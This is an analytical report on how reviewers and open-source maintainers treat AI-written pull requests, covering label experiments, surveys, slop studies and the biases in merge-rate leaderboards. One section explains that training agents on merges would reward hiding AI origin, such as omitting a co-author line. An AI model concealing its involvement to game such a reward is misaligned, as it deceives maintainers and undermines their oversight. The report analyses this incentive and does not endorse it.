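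Participants may also have missed the AI label. It was one sentence in the commit message, while the author's job title appeared next to a name and photo in a header that stayed on screen. Butler and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had noticed the label. In the optional written feedback, participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses about code with the AI label and seven of 236 about the rest, so at least some had read it.

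If people who missed the sentence showed no penalty, the penalty among those who noticed it equals the average penalty divided by the share who noticed. The data are consistent with an average penalty of up to 0.130, so a penalty of 0.28 among those who noticed is possible if fewer than about 46% did. That share seems low for a sentence that made up much of a short message, but participants were not reading very carefully. When asked for the author's job level, they gave the assigned level only 48.1% of the time, though Butler and colleagues think many took the question to be about how skilled the author seemed.

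The studies also differ in whether participants judged the author or the code. The clearest penalties are on competence and trust, which are judgments of the author. Where reviewers rated or accepted the code, only the small 2020 study found an effect. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses merges to assess agents, since a maintainer can merge good code from someone they think little of. But open source maintainers also have to decide whether that person will answer questions and fix what breaks. Participants in these experiments didn't have to maintain the code afterwards, so a low opinion of the author affected their decisions about the code less than it might in a real project.

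Butler and colleagues suggest that reviewers' ratings also depend on whether the label describes an autonomous machine or a person with a tool. Reviewers in 2020 judged a program working alone, while the label at Microsoft named a human author who remained responsible. But Singh and colleagues attributed the suggestion to AI and still found no penalty. Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust an AI agent working alone more than a person who admits to using AI for the same task, because shared authorship makes it unclear who is in charge. If they are right, a PR from an openly autonomous agent might get a fairer reading than one from a person who discloses using Claude.

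The penalties in these experiments are too small to account for a very large difference in acceptance. Suppose a maintainer accepts every patch that makes a good enough overall impression, and that 68% of patches do, the acceptance rate for human-written patches in METR's blind review. Lowering every impression by 0.31 standard deviations would reduce the rate to about 56%, and lowering it by 0.46 would reduce it to about 50%. These drops are probably overestimates, because the calculation treats the full penalty on the author's competence as a penalty on the code.

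### What reviewers report about themselves

Reviewers describe a much stronger reaction to AI when researchers simply ask them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* draws on the same survey of 239 practitioners as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and compares how they would treat PRs by human developers and PRs generated mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written PRs | AI-written PRs |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
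| Would approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would approve mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change with a part they can't verify in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Rahman and colleagues compared each person's two answers and found that 64.9% started with less trust in AI-written PRs, 24.3% with the same trust and 10.9% with more. They also found that 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written PR.

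Respondents weren't stricter with AI PRs on every criterion. Missing or weak tests would lead 47.7% of them to stop reviewing a human PR and 46.9% to stop reviewing an AI one. They also used about the same number of methods to check difficult logic in both. AI authorship was "not a categorical rejection signal", according to the other paper from the survey. Respondents would still review an AI-written PR that met their conditions.

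These answers don't measure a provenance penalty, mainly because respondents weren't judging the same code. When asked about AI-written PRs, they presumably thought of the ones they had seen, which may well have been worse than the human-written ones. If a reviewer has found 80% of human PRs and 50% of AI PRs to be correct, reporting lower initial trust in AI PRs accurately reflects that experience. The same reviewer might still rate two identical patches equally after reading them, even when told that AI wrote one, and the provenance penalty would then be zero.

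The answer about tests comes closest to a double standard, because respondents gave tests less weight when AI was involved. But they may have had different tests in mind. Some wrote that AI-written tests were superficial, which is a reason to check the logic instead.

The questionnaire could also have exaggerated the contrast. The questions about human PRs always came first, on the same page as the matching questions about AI, which encourages people to think about what should be different. Some of the answer options also differed between the two sets. One trust cue for human PRs was the author's familiarity with that part of the code, while for AI PRs it was the prompter's familiarity.

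People also report their own reviewing inaccurately. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every participant looked at the contributor's profile picture, but only 2% reported doing so. Reviewers may similarly understate or overstate how much an AI label affects them. They may be influenced by labels they claim to ignore, or they may claim to block doubtful AI code but let it through at the end of a long day.

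In the survey, people who had reviewed many AI-written PRs had only a slightly smaller trust gap, and the typical respondent in every experience group trusted AI PRs one scale point less than human ones. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in companies if familiarity with AI removes the penalty. But using AI is a different experience from reviewing what strangers do with it. An engineer who gets good results from an agent every day has a reason to respect AI-written code. A maintainer who has closed 40 careless PRs also has a lot of experience, but it gives them a reason to distrust the next one.

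### The missing experiment on volunteer maintainers

There doesn't appear to be a published label experiment in which volunteer maintainers decide on fully agent-authored PRs to their own projects. Rahman and colleagues compared their survey with related research in October 2026. They listed the experiments by Huang, Tang and Singh but none of this kind, and called for controlled review studies as a next step.

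Maintainers may penalize code labeled as AI-written more or less than reviewers did in the existing studies. The penalty could be larger than at Microsoft because maintainers deal with strangers instead of colleagues, review in their spare time, and may have spent the past year closing low-quality AI submissions. But many maintainers write code with agents every day, which was associated with a smaller penalty at the Chinese company. Maintainers who know a project well can also judge a patch on its merits, whereas the Microsoft participants had little information besides the code and a job title.

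A useful experiment would give maintainers patches for their own project and randomly label each one as coming from a person, a person using AI, or an agent working alone. It would need both good and bad patches to distinguish prejudice from useful caution. It should also check whether the maintainers noticed the labels.

False labels on live PRs would deceive people about code they are going to run, so reviewers would have to work in private copies of the project. Alebachew and Brown planned a similar experiment on bias in code review, using code from open source PRs with randomly assigned author labels. They would not mention bias in the initial briefing, then would explain the real purpose and ask each participant for permission to use the data.

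The experiment would also have to be fairly large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 40% to 30%, researchers would need about 350 independent reviews for each label. METR's four maintainers reviewed 343 patches in total, so comparing just two labels would take about twice as much reviewing, and comparing all three about three times as much.

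## How does AI origin affect merge decisions in real projects?

Without an experiment that shows volunteer maintainers the same code with different authorship labels, the best evidence of how they treat AI-written code is their decisions on real pull requests. Sometimes maintainers say they are closing a pull request because AI wrote it. More often, researchers have to infer the effect of AI origin from merge rates, which also depend on what the change does, who sent it and who has permission to merge it.

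### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose) searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for PRs that maintainers had marked as slop. Maintainers often rename or label such PRs, so the search covered titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", and labels such as "ai-pr" and "rejected ai". It found 1,959 PRs. Removing 173 false matches, such as those where "slop" meant something else, left 1,786 PRs from 76 repositories, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

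The monthly count stayed at five or fewer until September 2025, when it reached 13. It was 50 in October, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and it stayed above 320 in June and July. Most of these PRs were small, with a median of 33 added lines and two changed files. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of them, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

Projects merged only 11 of the 1,786 PRs (0.6%). The researchers compare this with a merge rate of 84.7% in a study from before AI coding tools, but the difference is not evidence for or against bias. Maintainers generally call a PR slop because they are turning it down, so a sample of such PRs would have a very low merge rate whoever wrote the code.

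The reasons maintainers gave are more informative. The table groups the study's roughly 25 categories into broader ones, and a single PR can count more than once.

| Maintainers' reason | Times given |
|---|---|
| Poor quality, unreasonable size, or changes that were inconsistent or made no sense | 244 |
| Pointless, trivial or speculative work, or an issue assigned to someone else | 158 |
| Failed builds or too little evidence of testing | 109 |
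| Duplicated, superseded or already fixed | 106 |
| Incorrect fix or possibly malicious code | 67 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Looked AI-generated, carried an AI signature, or met an objection to AI in principle | 133 |
| Author's profile, or no reply from the author | 102 |
| Broke other rules or misused the repository | 101 |

The first five rows concern the change itself and make up 684 of the 1,161 stated reasons (59%). Another 274 (24%) concern the use of AI or the project's rules about it. Some of those are not objections to AI-written code, because the contributor broke a policy by not disclosing AI use or by having AI write the PR description.

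In 117 cases, the only reason given for closing the PR was that it looked AI-generated, a category the researchers call "looks AI to me". Bots gave the same reason in another 54. The automatic message at Refined GitHub, a browser extension, reads "This looks like an AI-generated PR", and the project sometimes asks for a screenshot to show that a person tested the change. Some maintainers had probably noticed real faults without listing them. Even so, these cases are the most direct evidence in project records that suspicion of AI can be enough to close a PR.

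The paper's summary says most of the PRs had no stated reason, but its table lists only 439 PRs as unspecified. That is about a quarter of the 1,779 that the researchers could still read, and 339 of the 439 came from two repositories.

### What a search for "slop" misses

Transformers, a machine learning library from Hugging Face, had 454 of the pull requests, and Click, a Python library for command-line programs, had 291. Together, these made up 42% of the dataset, and neither project merged any of them. The maintainers' comments show that Click doesn't allow generative AI at all and that Transformers doesn't allow it for a first contribution. Many of these pull requests would therefore have failed however good the code was.

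*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIDev, the dataset behind most studies of agents' PRs, naturally leaves out repositories that ban such PRs. A strict project can therefore contribute hundreds of refusals to a study of slop but be missing from a study of agents' merge rates.

Raskin and colleagues checked how many of their matches were correct, but they couldn't estimate how much slop they had missed. Their search can't find deleted PRs or PRs that maintainers closed without renaming or labelling them. Seven of the PRs they found had disappeared before they could read them. The count of 76 affected repositories is therefore a minimum. Part of the growth may also come from more maintainers using the word "slop", though that would hardly explain a rise from 13 a month to over 300.

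The dataset also depends on maintainers guessing correctly that a PR was AI-generated. Most of the contributors had disclosed nothing, and an inexperienced person can write a pointless patch without AI. Only 4.1% of the contributors protested, which suggests that most of the guesses were right. But half of the rejected PRs were closed within about six and a half hours, and some wrongly accused newcomers may have left without protesting.

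### When the author also makes the decision

Comparing merge rates requires successful PRs as well as failed ones, but in many successful PRs, the person who submitted the change also merged it.

Yoshioka and colleagues studied 33,596 PRs by agents and 6,618 by people. They recorded 64 characteristics of each PR and used a regression model to find which were associated with merging. Characteristics of the submitter accounted for 69% of the model's explanatory power for human PRs and 76% for agents' PRs. These shares come largely from one variable, whether the submitter also closed the PR, so they don't necessarily mean that maintainers mostly judge the sender. When the submitter did close the PR, the odds of a merge were 219 times higher for human PRs and 5,419 times higher for agents' PRs.

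People with permission to merge discard few of their own PRs, so odds that extreme aren't a sign of reputation. Submitters merged 77.5% of the successful agent PRs themselves, compared with 57.6% of the successful human ones.

Differences among the agents support this explanation. Given one merged and one unmerged PR from the same agent, the model would identify the merged one 99.7% of the time for Codex, 81% for Devin, and 77.5% for Copilot. Codex users can often merge their own PRs, whereas Devin and Copilot submit under their own accounts. The near-perfect predictions for Codex therefore probably reflect who had permission to merge, which has little to do with how maintainers judge AI-written code.

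The study also found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for human PRs and 2.8% lower odds for agents' PRs. This may be because reviewers have less patience with agents, or because they comment on agents' PRs mainly when something needs correcting, so that more comments indicate worse code.

Abandoned PRs add to the uncertainty because Yoshioka and colleagues count any open PR as unmerged. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 agent PRs, of which 354 were merged, 219 were closed and 102 were still open. The merge rate is 52% if open PRs count as failures and 62% if they are left out. A maintainer may have ignored an open PR on purpose, or nobody may have looked at it yet.

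### Does AI help outsiders get code merged?

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) seems to show that AI improves an outsider's chances of getting a PR merged. The study compared AI-assisted PRs from AIDev with 174,567 PRs that people opened in the same repositories over the same period without a visible agent. It grouped submitters by how much of the existing code each had written before the project's first AI-assisted PR.

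Among PRs from people who had written none of the existing code, projects merged 84.8% of the AI-assisted ones and 78.4% of the rest. But 87% of the merged AI-assisted PRs in this group had no comments or reviews from anyone except the author or a bot. The merged AI-assisted PRs also took about four hours to merge on average, compared with almost four days for those without AI.

Outsiders rarely get their code merged that quickly and quietly, so many of these supposed outsiders were probably team members who had joined recently or had written the earlier code under another account. The researchers did not link accounts belonging to the same person. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may also have used AI mostly for easy tasks.

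The last two columns of this table use the study's published counts to leave out every PR that had no feedback from another person.

| Submitter's share of the existing code | AI-assisted, all | Without AI, all | AI-assisted, with feedback | Without AI, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of code owners | 73.2% | 89.7% | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| Lower half of code owners | 73.3% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 85.8% |
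| None | 84.8% | 78.4% | 71.8% | 79.1% |

Among people with no earlier code, leaving out silent merges turns a six-point lead for AI-assisted PRs into a seven-point deficit. This reversal shows that the apparent advantage depends on PRs that may have had no independent review. The deficit doesn't measure the provenance penalty, because reviewers comment more when something is wrong, so leaving out silent merges removes many of the easiest successes. In this group, it removes 87% of the merged AI-assisted PRs but only 23% of the other merged PRs.

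The largest difference, 24 points, is among the people who had written the most code. If distrust of AI were the main cause, we would expect the difference to be smallest in this group, because its members are maintainers or people the maintainers already know. These contributors may be using agents to try out ideas and discarding the ones that don't work.

PRs from agents' own accounts had the lowest merge rate, at 55.3%, partly because Devin closes its own inactive PRs. Almost all PRs from these accounts received feedback from someone other than the author. But the agent counts as the author, so that feedback can include comments from the person who started the agent, and we can't tell how much came from independent reviewers.

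### The fall in merges for one-time contributors

Another approach does not require identifying AI-written PRs. Afroz and colleagues took weekly figures from 294 popular repositories for 2023 and 2024 and used a statistical model to estimate what 2025 would have looked like if the earlier pattern had continued. They then compared this counterfactual with what happened. They chose 2025 because complaints about AI contributions became common that year.

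The merge rate for one-time contributors, people who had submitted only one PR or issue to a repository, was 18.18% below the projection in relative terms. The absolute difference was about nine percentage points, which implies a merge rate of roughly 41% instead of the projected 50%. For people who had contributed more than once, the relative difference was only 3.45%.

These people may have been sending worse patches, which would fit what maintainers describe. Maintainers may also have become more suspicious of strangers, or may have had so many PRs to read that they closed or ignored more of them, including good ones from people who had never used AI. The data can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't observe who used AI. They also acknowledge that other changes in 2025 could have contributed. Formal AI policies probably explain little of the fall, since projects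 wrote most of them in 2026.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. For all contributors together, the merge rate was 1.06% below its projection, a smaller fall than in either group. The overall fall would normally lie between the two groups' falls unless the mix of PRs changed, and the mix hardly changed, since the number of PRs rose by 5.8% in one group and 6.9% in the other. The model projects each series separately, and the projections are evidently inconsistent. Weighting the two groups by their number of PRs gives an overall fall of about three points, rather than the reported 1.06%. That discrepancy is small compared with the nine-point fall for one-time contributors, so their fall is probably real.

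As a check, Afroz and colleagues ran the model as if the change had come in January 2024. It correctly showed no significant effect on PRs overall, but they did not report this check for one-time contributors alone.

One-time contributors also accounted for very little of the growth in volume, sending about 25 of the roughly 520 extra PRs a week across all the repositories. Nearly all the rest came from repeat contributors, some of whom were probably employees using agents on their own company's project.

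### What undisclosed AI use does to the comparison

Comparing AI-written pull requests with human ones requires knowing which are which, and contributors partly control that information. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) describes developers' statements about AI as "strategic communication rather than simple transparency". This finding fits the experiments in which people thought less of colleagues who disclosed AI use.

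Selective disclosure can make the merge rates of human and AI PRs appear to differ when they don't. Suppose a project receives 200 PRs written by people and 200 written with AI, and merges 60% of each. Half of the AI PRs don't disclose AI use. They tend to come from careful contributors whose work passes for their own, so the project merges 80% of them, compared with 40% of the PRs that disclose AI. A researcher who relies on disclosure will find a merge rate of 40% for AI PRs and 67% (200 of 300) for PRs counted as human, although the project treated everyone equally and the two kinds of code were equally good.

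The error can also go the other way if careless people are the ones who hide AI use. Among the PRs that maintainers called slop, 84.5% had no disclosure. A researcher who trusted the PR descriptions would count those rejections as human failures, which would make people look worse and AI look better.

Rules against undisclosed AI use make the records even harder to interpret. Hora and colleagues report that maintainers at Deno can reject a PR merely because they suspect undisclosed AI use. Most datasets would classify such a PR as human-written because it has no visible sign of AI. Its rejection would then lower the human merge rate, even though suspicion of AI was the only reason for it.

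*a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers commits to 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most widely used software packages. The share of commits declaring AI use rose quickly, from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The result depends heavily on the method. Over the first half of 2026, the share was 4.13% when counting four kinds of declaration, while RedMonk looked for two kinds in fifteen large projects and found less than 1%.

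Projects' own policies probably contributed to the rise in disclosure. In *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished*, Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich compared repositories' behaviour around the adoption of AI policies. Rahman and colleagues report that the study linked adopting an explicit policy to more disclosure, richer discussion during review and differences in code quality. It's hard to say how much of this the policies caused, because projects tend to write a policy when AI contributions are already increasing, and disclosure was rising across open source at the same time.

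If a policy does increase disclosure, some PRs that would have passed as human now count as AI-assisted. When these are better than the ones contributors already disclosed, the merge rate for AI-assisted PRs goes up even if agents haven't improved and reviewers haven't changed their minds. Longer discussions are also ambiguous, because a reviewer who reads "written with Claude" may ask more questions out of distrust or because they now know what to ask about.

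### GitHub's limits on who may open a pull request

In 2026 GitHub gave maintainers ways to stop PRs before anyone reads the code. In February it added settings that let them restrict who can open PRs in a repository or turn PRs off entirely. In June it added a cap on how many PRs a person can have open at once if they don't have write access (permission to change the project's code directly). Raskin and colleagues list both changes among the responses to slop.

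These settings depend on who the sender is, and when GitHub blocks a PR, no rejection is recorded. The settings can also change merge rates indirectly. Suppose someone has ten patches ready, of which three are good. Without a cap, they submit all ten and the project merges 30%. With a cap of three, they would probably submit the most promising ones first, and the merge rate could be much higher even though the agent wrote the same patches. Merge rates from before and after June 2026 may therefore not be comparable in projects that use the cap.

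Maintainers justify such limits mainly by the time that bad contributions take. Afroz and colleagues quote one account of bad PRs in which "rejecting them takes more time than just writing the code". According to a mailing list for open source mentors, one project had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. Mentors also say that reviewing has become less useful as teaching. They used to be able to see from a patch what had confused its author, but "now these gaps are smeared by LLM".

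A limit on senders also takes little effort to enforce, and it works even when the maintainer can't tell who wrote the code. Nobody has to prove that a contributor used AI, so the limit avoids the false accusations that a rule like Deno's can produce.

Limits on PRs mostly affect people who are new to a project, but how much depends on the limit. A cap on open PRs hardly affects someone sending a single first patch. Turning PRs off, or accepting them only from existing collaborators, shuts that person out completely. Automatic checks on a sender's profile are somewhere in between. The common reasons the Transformers bot lists for flagging a PR include copying an unusual number of repositories in one day and having a new GitHub account, which a student making a first contribution may well have.

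In the short term, a project loses little code by excluding occasional contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite an older study in which occasional contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but only 1.7% of the commits. But some of them would have become regular contributors, and a project may not notice their absence for years. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap", in which a project protects its maintainers today by cutting off the people who would have replaced them.

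Their own figures suggest that banning all strangers would also turn away a lot of good work. Even after the fall in 2025, projects were merging about two in five PRs from one-time contributors. Those PRs came from large, active projects before the surge of 2026, so the share is probably lower now at a project like Click.

Maintainers seem to prefer filters based on the contribution. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 open source practitioners, 73% said they were likely to adopt stricter automatic tests, and 71% were likely to close PRs without review if they had obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites. Sixty-seven percent liked the idea of asking contributors to show that they understood their change. Only 39% were likely to require a verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. The reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed similarly cared more about how a newcomer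 behaved during the current review than about the newcomer's profile.

Afroz and colleagues therefore suggest asking newcomers for small signs of involvement before a review, such as why the change is needed and which alternatives they tried. These questions should be easy for someone who has worked on the problem and tedious for someone sending dozens of patches. But an agent can answer them too, and the researchers leave open how long agents would take to learn to pass such a check.

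## What goes wrong when merge decisions are used to score agents, and what corrects it?

Ranking agents by the share of their pull requests that projects merge can put them in the wrong order, because merges also depend on things other than quality. The measure is appealing because it is easy to count and seems to reflect the judgment of the people best placed to assess the work.

### Who scores agents by their merges?

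PR Arena, a public leaderboard that Willison described in October 2025, searches GitHub every three hours for PRs credited to coding agents and charts each agent's "success rate". Tembo's *AI Coding Agents* (2025), a similar leaderboard from a company that has its own agent, put Devin at 93%, Codex at 88% and Copilot at 61%. Merge figures also appear in advertising. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* cites hundreds of thousands of merged PRs, and the software review site G2 lists Cognition's claim that projects merge about 67% of Devin's PRs, up from about 34%.

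Researchers also use merges to score agents. In *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, Sayagh (2025) studied which kinds of issues agents handle well by counting 3,180 of Copilot's pull requests as successes if they were merged and failures if they were closed without merging.

Merge decisions are also used as a training signal. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a model that predicts from the record of an agent's work whether the work succeeded. Developers can use its scores to choose among several attempts or as a reward in agent training. The data came from real sessions, divided into 151,837 segments, each covering one user request and the work that followed. Only 6% of the segments had a known merge outcome. The researchers consider even those labels noisy because all segments linked to a PR get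 the same label, although several sessions can contribute to one PR and a user may undo the agent's changes before merging.

Published merge rates for a single agent can differ by about ten percentage points. Amplifying's *Devin* (2026) gives Devin a rate of 70.4% for the eight weeks to mid-October, while Amplifying (2026) had given 60.3% two months earlier.

| Source | PRs counted | Devin's merge rate |
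|---|---|---|
| Tembo | PRs on GitHub up to August 2025 | 93% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 3,380 closed PRs in projects with 500 or more stars | 54% |
| Qi and colleagues | Agents' PRs, almost all Devin's, in five projects, January to June 2025 | 41% |
| Amplifying | 63,599 public PRs, June to August 2026 | 60% |
| Amplifying | 83,590 public PRs, August to October 2026 | 70% |

The first three figures differ mostly in which PRs they count. They cover overlapping periods, so changes in Devin can't explain much of the difference. Devin may have improved between Amplifying's two readings, but its users also changed. In the earlier reading, 1,756 people had opened the roughly 12,600 most recent PRs sampled, compared with 1,220 in the later one.

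Another problem with comparing agents is that products open PRs at different stages of the work, as a developer of coding agents at GitHub noted in the online discussion *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance*. A Codex user can revise or abandon an attempt in private and open a PR only when satisfied with it. Copilot opens the PR before starting on the code. The same abandoned attempt therefore counts as a failure for Copilot but isn't counted at all for Codex.

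### A simple model of the merge decision

Call a change good if a careful maintainer with plenty of time, who didn't know where it came from, would accept it. Let *q* be the share of an agent's changes that are good. Let *g* be the chance that a reviewer accepts a good change, and *b* the chance that the reviewer accepts a bad one. Finally, let *c* be the chance that anyone with authority makes a decision before the PR goes stale. Then:

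merge rate = *c* × [*q* × *g* + (1 − *q*) × *b*]

Only *q* measures the agent's work. The project's capacity determines *c*, while *g* and *b* depend on where the change appears to come from and on the sender's standing. If a project has time for only three quarters of its PRs, every agent's merge rate there falls by a quarter, so an agent that people mostly use on busy projects will look worse than it is.

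Even *q* partly reflects the person who set the task, so an agent can score higher because its users write better issues. Copilot's PRs were merged more often when the issue was short, well scoped and clear about how to make the change. Sayagh found that a model based mainly on such features of the issue can pick the merged PR from a pair of one merged and one closed about 72% of the time.

Merge rates can depend heavily on the submitter's standing in a project. The five projects that Qi and colleagues examined merged 41% of agents' pull requests (PRs) and 80% of people's. About 21 points of that 39-point difference came from PRs that nobody other than the author had approved. Among those, 61% of the human PRs were merged anyway, usually by their own authors, but only 12% of the agents' were. When only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the rates are similar, at 39% for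 agents and 35% for people. A naive reader of the overall merge rates would have attributed the whole difference to code quality.

The project also affects whether a PR is merged, more so for agents than for people. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared agent and human PRs in 280 repositories. After adjusting for the size of the change and features of the repository, Russo found that the variance in rejection between repositories was 2.39 times as large for agents' PRs as for people's. A leaderboard that pools projects therefore partly measures which projects people use each agent on.

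### How hiding AI use can reverse a ranking

Suppose reviewers accept 85% of good changes and 15% of bad ones, but only 70% and 10% if they believe AI wrote them. Every PR gets a decision, so *c* is 1. Agent A always discloses that it is an AI, and Agent B never does.

| | Good changes | What reviewers believe | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | AI wrote it | 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 52% |
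| Agent B | 60% | A person wrote it | 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57% |

A, the better agent, ranks second. If it hid its origin as B does, its merge rate would rise by 12 points to 64%. To match B while disclosing, A would have to produce good changes 78% of the time. These numbers are invented, and experiments with labels have found penalties ranging from none to moderate. But a penalty a little over half as large as this one would give the two agents equal merge rates.

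The stricter reviewing does benefit the projects. Of A's merged changes, 94% are good (0.49 of 0.52), compared with 89% of B's (0.51 of 0.57). A's code is better than B's, both overall and among merged changes, but A still gets the lower score.

Whether hiding AI use improves an agent's score depends on who calculates the score. A public leaderboard counts only PRs it can trace to an agent, so it leaves out PRs whose AI use is hidden. Users could raise an agent's merge rate there by hiding its involvement only in projects that dislike AI, which would remove many refusals from the count. A company with records of its own agent's sessions can count every PR, including those that reviewers took for human work. Wang and colleagues, for example, link PRs to sessions through the commit identifiers in the agent's logs.

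If a developer used merges from such records as a training reward, the agent would be rewarded for anything that made its work pass as human, such as omitting the co-author line. That could raise its merge rate more than a modest improvement in its code would. A would add 12 points to its merge rate by hiding its involvement, but only six by continuing to disclose it and raising its share of good changes from 70% to 80%.

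Contributors face the same incentive, which may be one reason why *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* found so little disclosure. Projects can push the other way by making disclosure useful to the person who discloses. The maintainers of Terraform, a tool for configuring servers, ask agents to identify themselves in the PR title "for expedited processing", as Hora and Robbes report. In the model, this raises *c* for PRs that disclose. If undisclosed PRs had only an 80% chance of getting a decision, A would get 51% by hiding and 52% by disclosing, and hiding would no longer pay. (The rule doesn't promise that the expedited decision will be a yes.)

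### Prejudice or reasonable inference?

A reviewer who treats AI-written code differently isn't necessarily prejudiced. Suppose that in a project's experience, good patches outnumber bad ones by 7 to 3 when people wrote them, while for AI the odds are 4 to 6. Two identical patches arrive, one from a person and one from an AI. Both pass a check that 60% of good patches and 20% of bad ones pass. Passing is three times as likely for a good patch (a likelihood ratio of 3), so it triples the odds that the patch is good:

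- For the person, the odds go from 7:3 to 21:3, which is a probability of 88%.
- For the AI, they go from 4:6 to 12:6, which is a probability of 67%.

A maintainer who merges only when at least 80% sure will accept the person's patch and refuse the AI's. If the starting odds are accurate, this is sound reasoning from everything the maintainer knows. To reach 80%, the evidence for the AI's patch would need a likelihood ratio of 6, compared with about 1.7 for the person's.

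A reviewer is prejudiced if they assume worse odds than the record supports, or refuse a patch whatever the evidence. One way to tell prejudice from inference is to supply more evidence. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 30, the human patch reaches 99% and the AI patch 95%, so the difference almost disappears. A reviewer who still refuses the AI patch is refusing it for some other reason.

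Some projects say they want contributors to disclose AI use so that maintainers can look for that extra evidence. Spec Kit's policy, which Yang and colleagues quote, says that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". Reviewing a patch more closely makes more sense than closing it when the patch is 67% likely to be good.

Real cases rarely reveal which of these is happening. In the agent framework crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, fed duplicate results to the language model. An automated AI review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the PR, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. Qi and colleagues found that the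 project's other two performance fixes by agents followed the same pattern. The code was the same, so its quality can't explain the different outcomes. Prejudice might explain them, but the human developer also had permission to merge and may have asked a colleague to review the change, while perhaps nobody was watching Devin's PR.

A maintainer deciding whether to accept a patch is weighing a risk, so the record of similar patches is relevant. Whether relying on that record distorts an agent's score depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know how often projects will accept its agent's work should count merges as they are, including the effects of reputation and prejudice. But a score meant to measure the quality of the agent's patches should exclude the influence of the record of similar patches, because it describes other patches.

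Merge decisions on one agent's patches may even reflect the quality of other agents' work. Agent A produces good changes 70% of the time, so a reviewer who knew its record would start from odds of 7:3 and accept the patch in the example. A reviewer who knows only that "an AI" wrote it starts from 4:6, so worse agents' work lowers A's score. The Linux kernel's shortened tag, which is now just "LLM", leaves reviewers in that position unless the submitter volunteers more.

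Scoring agents by merge rates can also be circular. For performance fixes, Qi and colleagues found that acceptance rose from 33% in repositories that had merged few of their earlier agent PRs to 84% in those that had merged many. They detected no such difference in the content, tests or measurements they coded. Some repositories may attract better work, but a merge rate partly reflects earlier merge decisions. If maintainers then take low merge rates as evidence that agents are bad, they are using the results of their own caution to justify it.

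### Merges that flatter the agent

Merge rates can also overstate the quality of an agent's work. When a project's owner merges the work without reading it, *g* and *b* are both 1, so the merge rate is 100% whatever the quality. Suppose this happens to half of Agent B's PRs, and reviewers decide the rest as before. B's merge rate rises from 57% to about 79%, even though the share of its changes that are good is still only 60%.

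Merges without a recorded review are common. In Amplifying's latest figures, 86.9% of Devin's merged PRs had no review record on GitHub, and the median time to merge in a smaller sample was 23 minutes. In repositories that belonged to companies or had at least ten stars, people had reviewed about half of the merged PRs. Russo found that projects merged 9.6% of agents' PRs within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

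Even a recorded review may not involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent and human pull requests (PRs) in the same repositories. Among agent PRs that had a review, AI tools alone reviewed 57.6%, people alone reviewed 8.1%, and both reviewed the rest. About a quarter of the human review comments on agent PRs were commands to an agent, so counting human comments also overstates how much people examined the code.

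Maintainers sometimes repair an agent's work before merging it. Peralta and colleagues found reviewer help in 15.4% of merges, all of which a leaderboard would count as full successes. Wang and colleagues use a finer measure, code survival, which is the share of an agent's lines that remain in the final merged change. If a maintainer replaces 40 of an agent's 100 lines, survival is 60%, but the merge still counts as a complete success. Their critics trained on survival predicted real outcomes better than those trained on merges, even though fewer segments had survival labels. Survival still counts a bad line as a success if nobody noticed it.

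Some faulty code does get merged. Qi and colleagues tested merged performance fixes and found that one, to a permission system, let a failed rule for one role block access granted by a parent role. The fix's own tests didn't cover that case. The researchers could run the tests for 28 of the fixes on the old code. For 17 of those, the tests passed there too, so they couldn't have shown that the fix achieved anything.

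### What each correction fixes and costs

| Correction | What it fixes | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Beliefs about provenance and standing | Paid reviewers, who may still guess |
| Human-written controls | Strict or inconsistent reviewers | More reviews, and patches at the same stage are hard to find |
| Coded reasons | Refusals over policy, duplicates or timing | Slow, and many PRs have no stated reason |
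| Excluding silent closures | Refusals that nobody can interpret | Misleading if silence depends on quality |
| Bounds for missing data | False certainty about silent closures | Often too wide to rank agents |
| Matched comparisons | Differences in project, size and date | Lost data, and differences nobody measured |
| Randomised labels | Unknown size of the provenance penalty | Large samples and some deception |
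| Later reverts | Bad changes that reviewers accepted | Rare, and silent on good changes refused |

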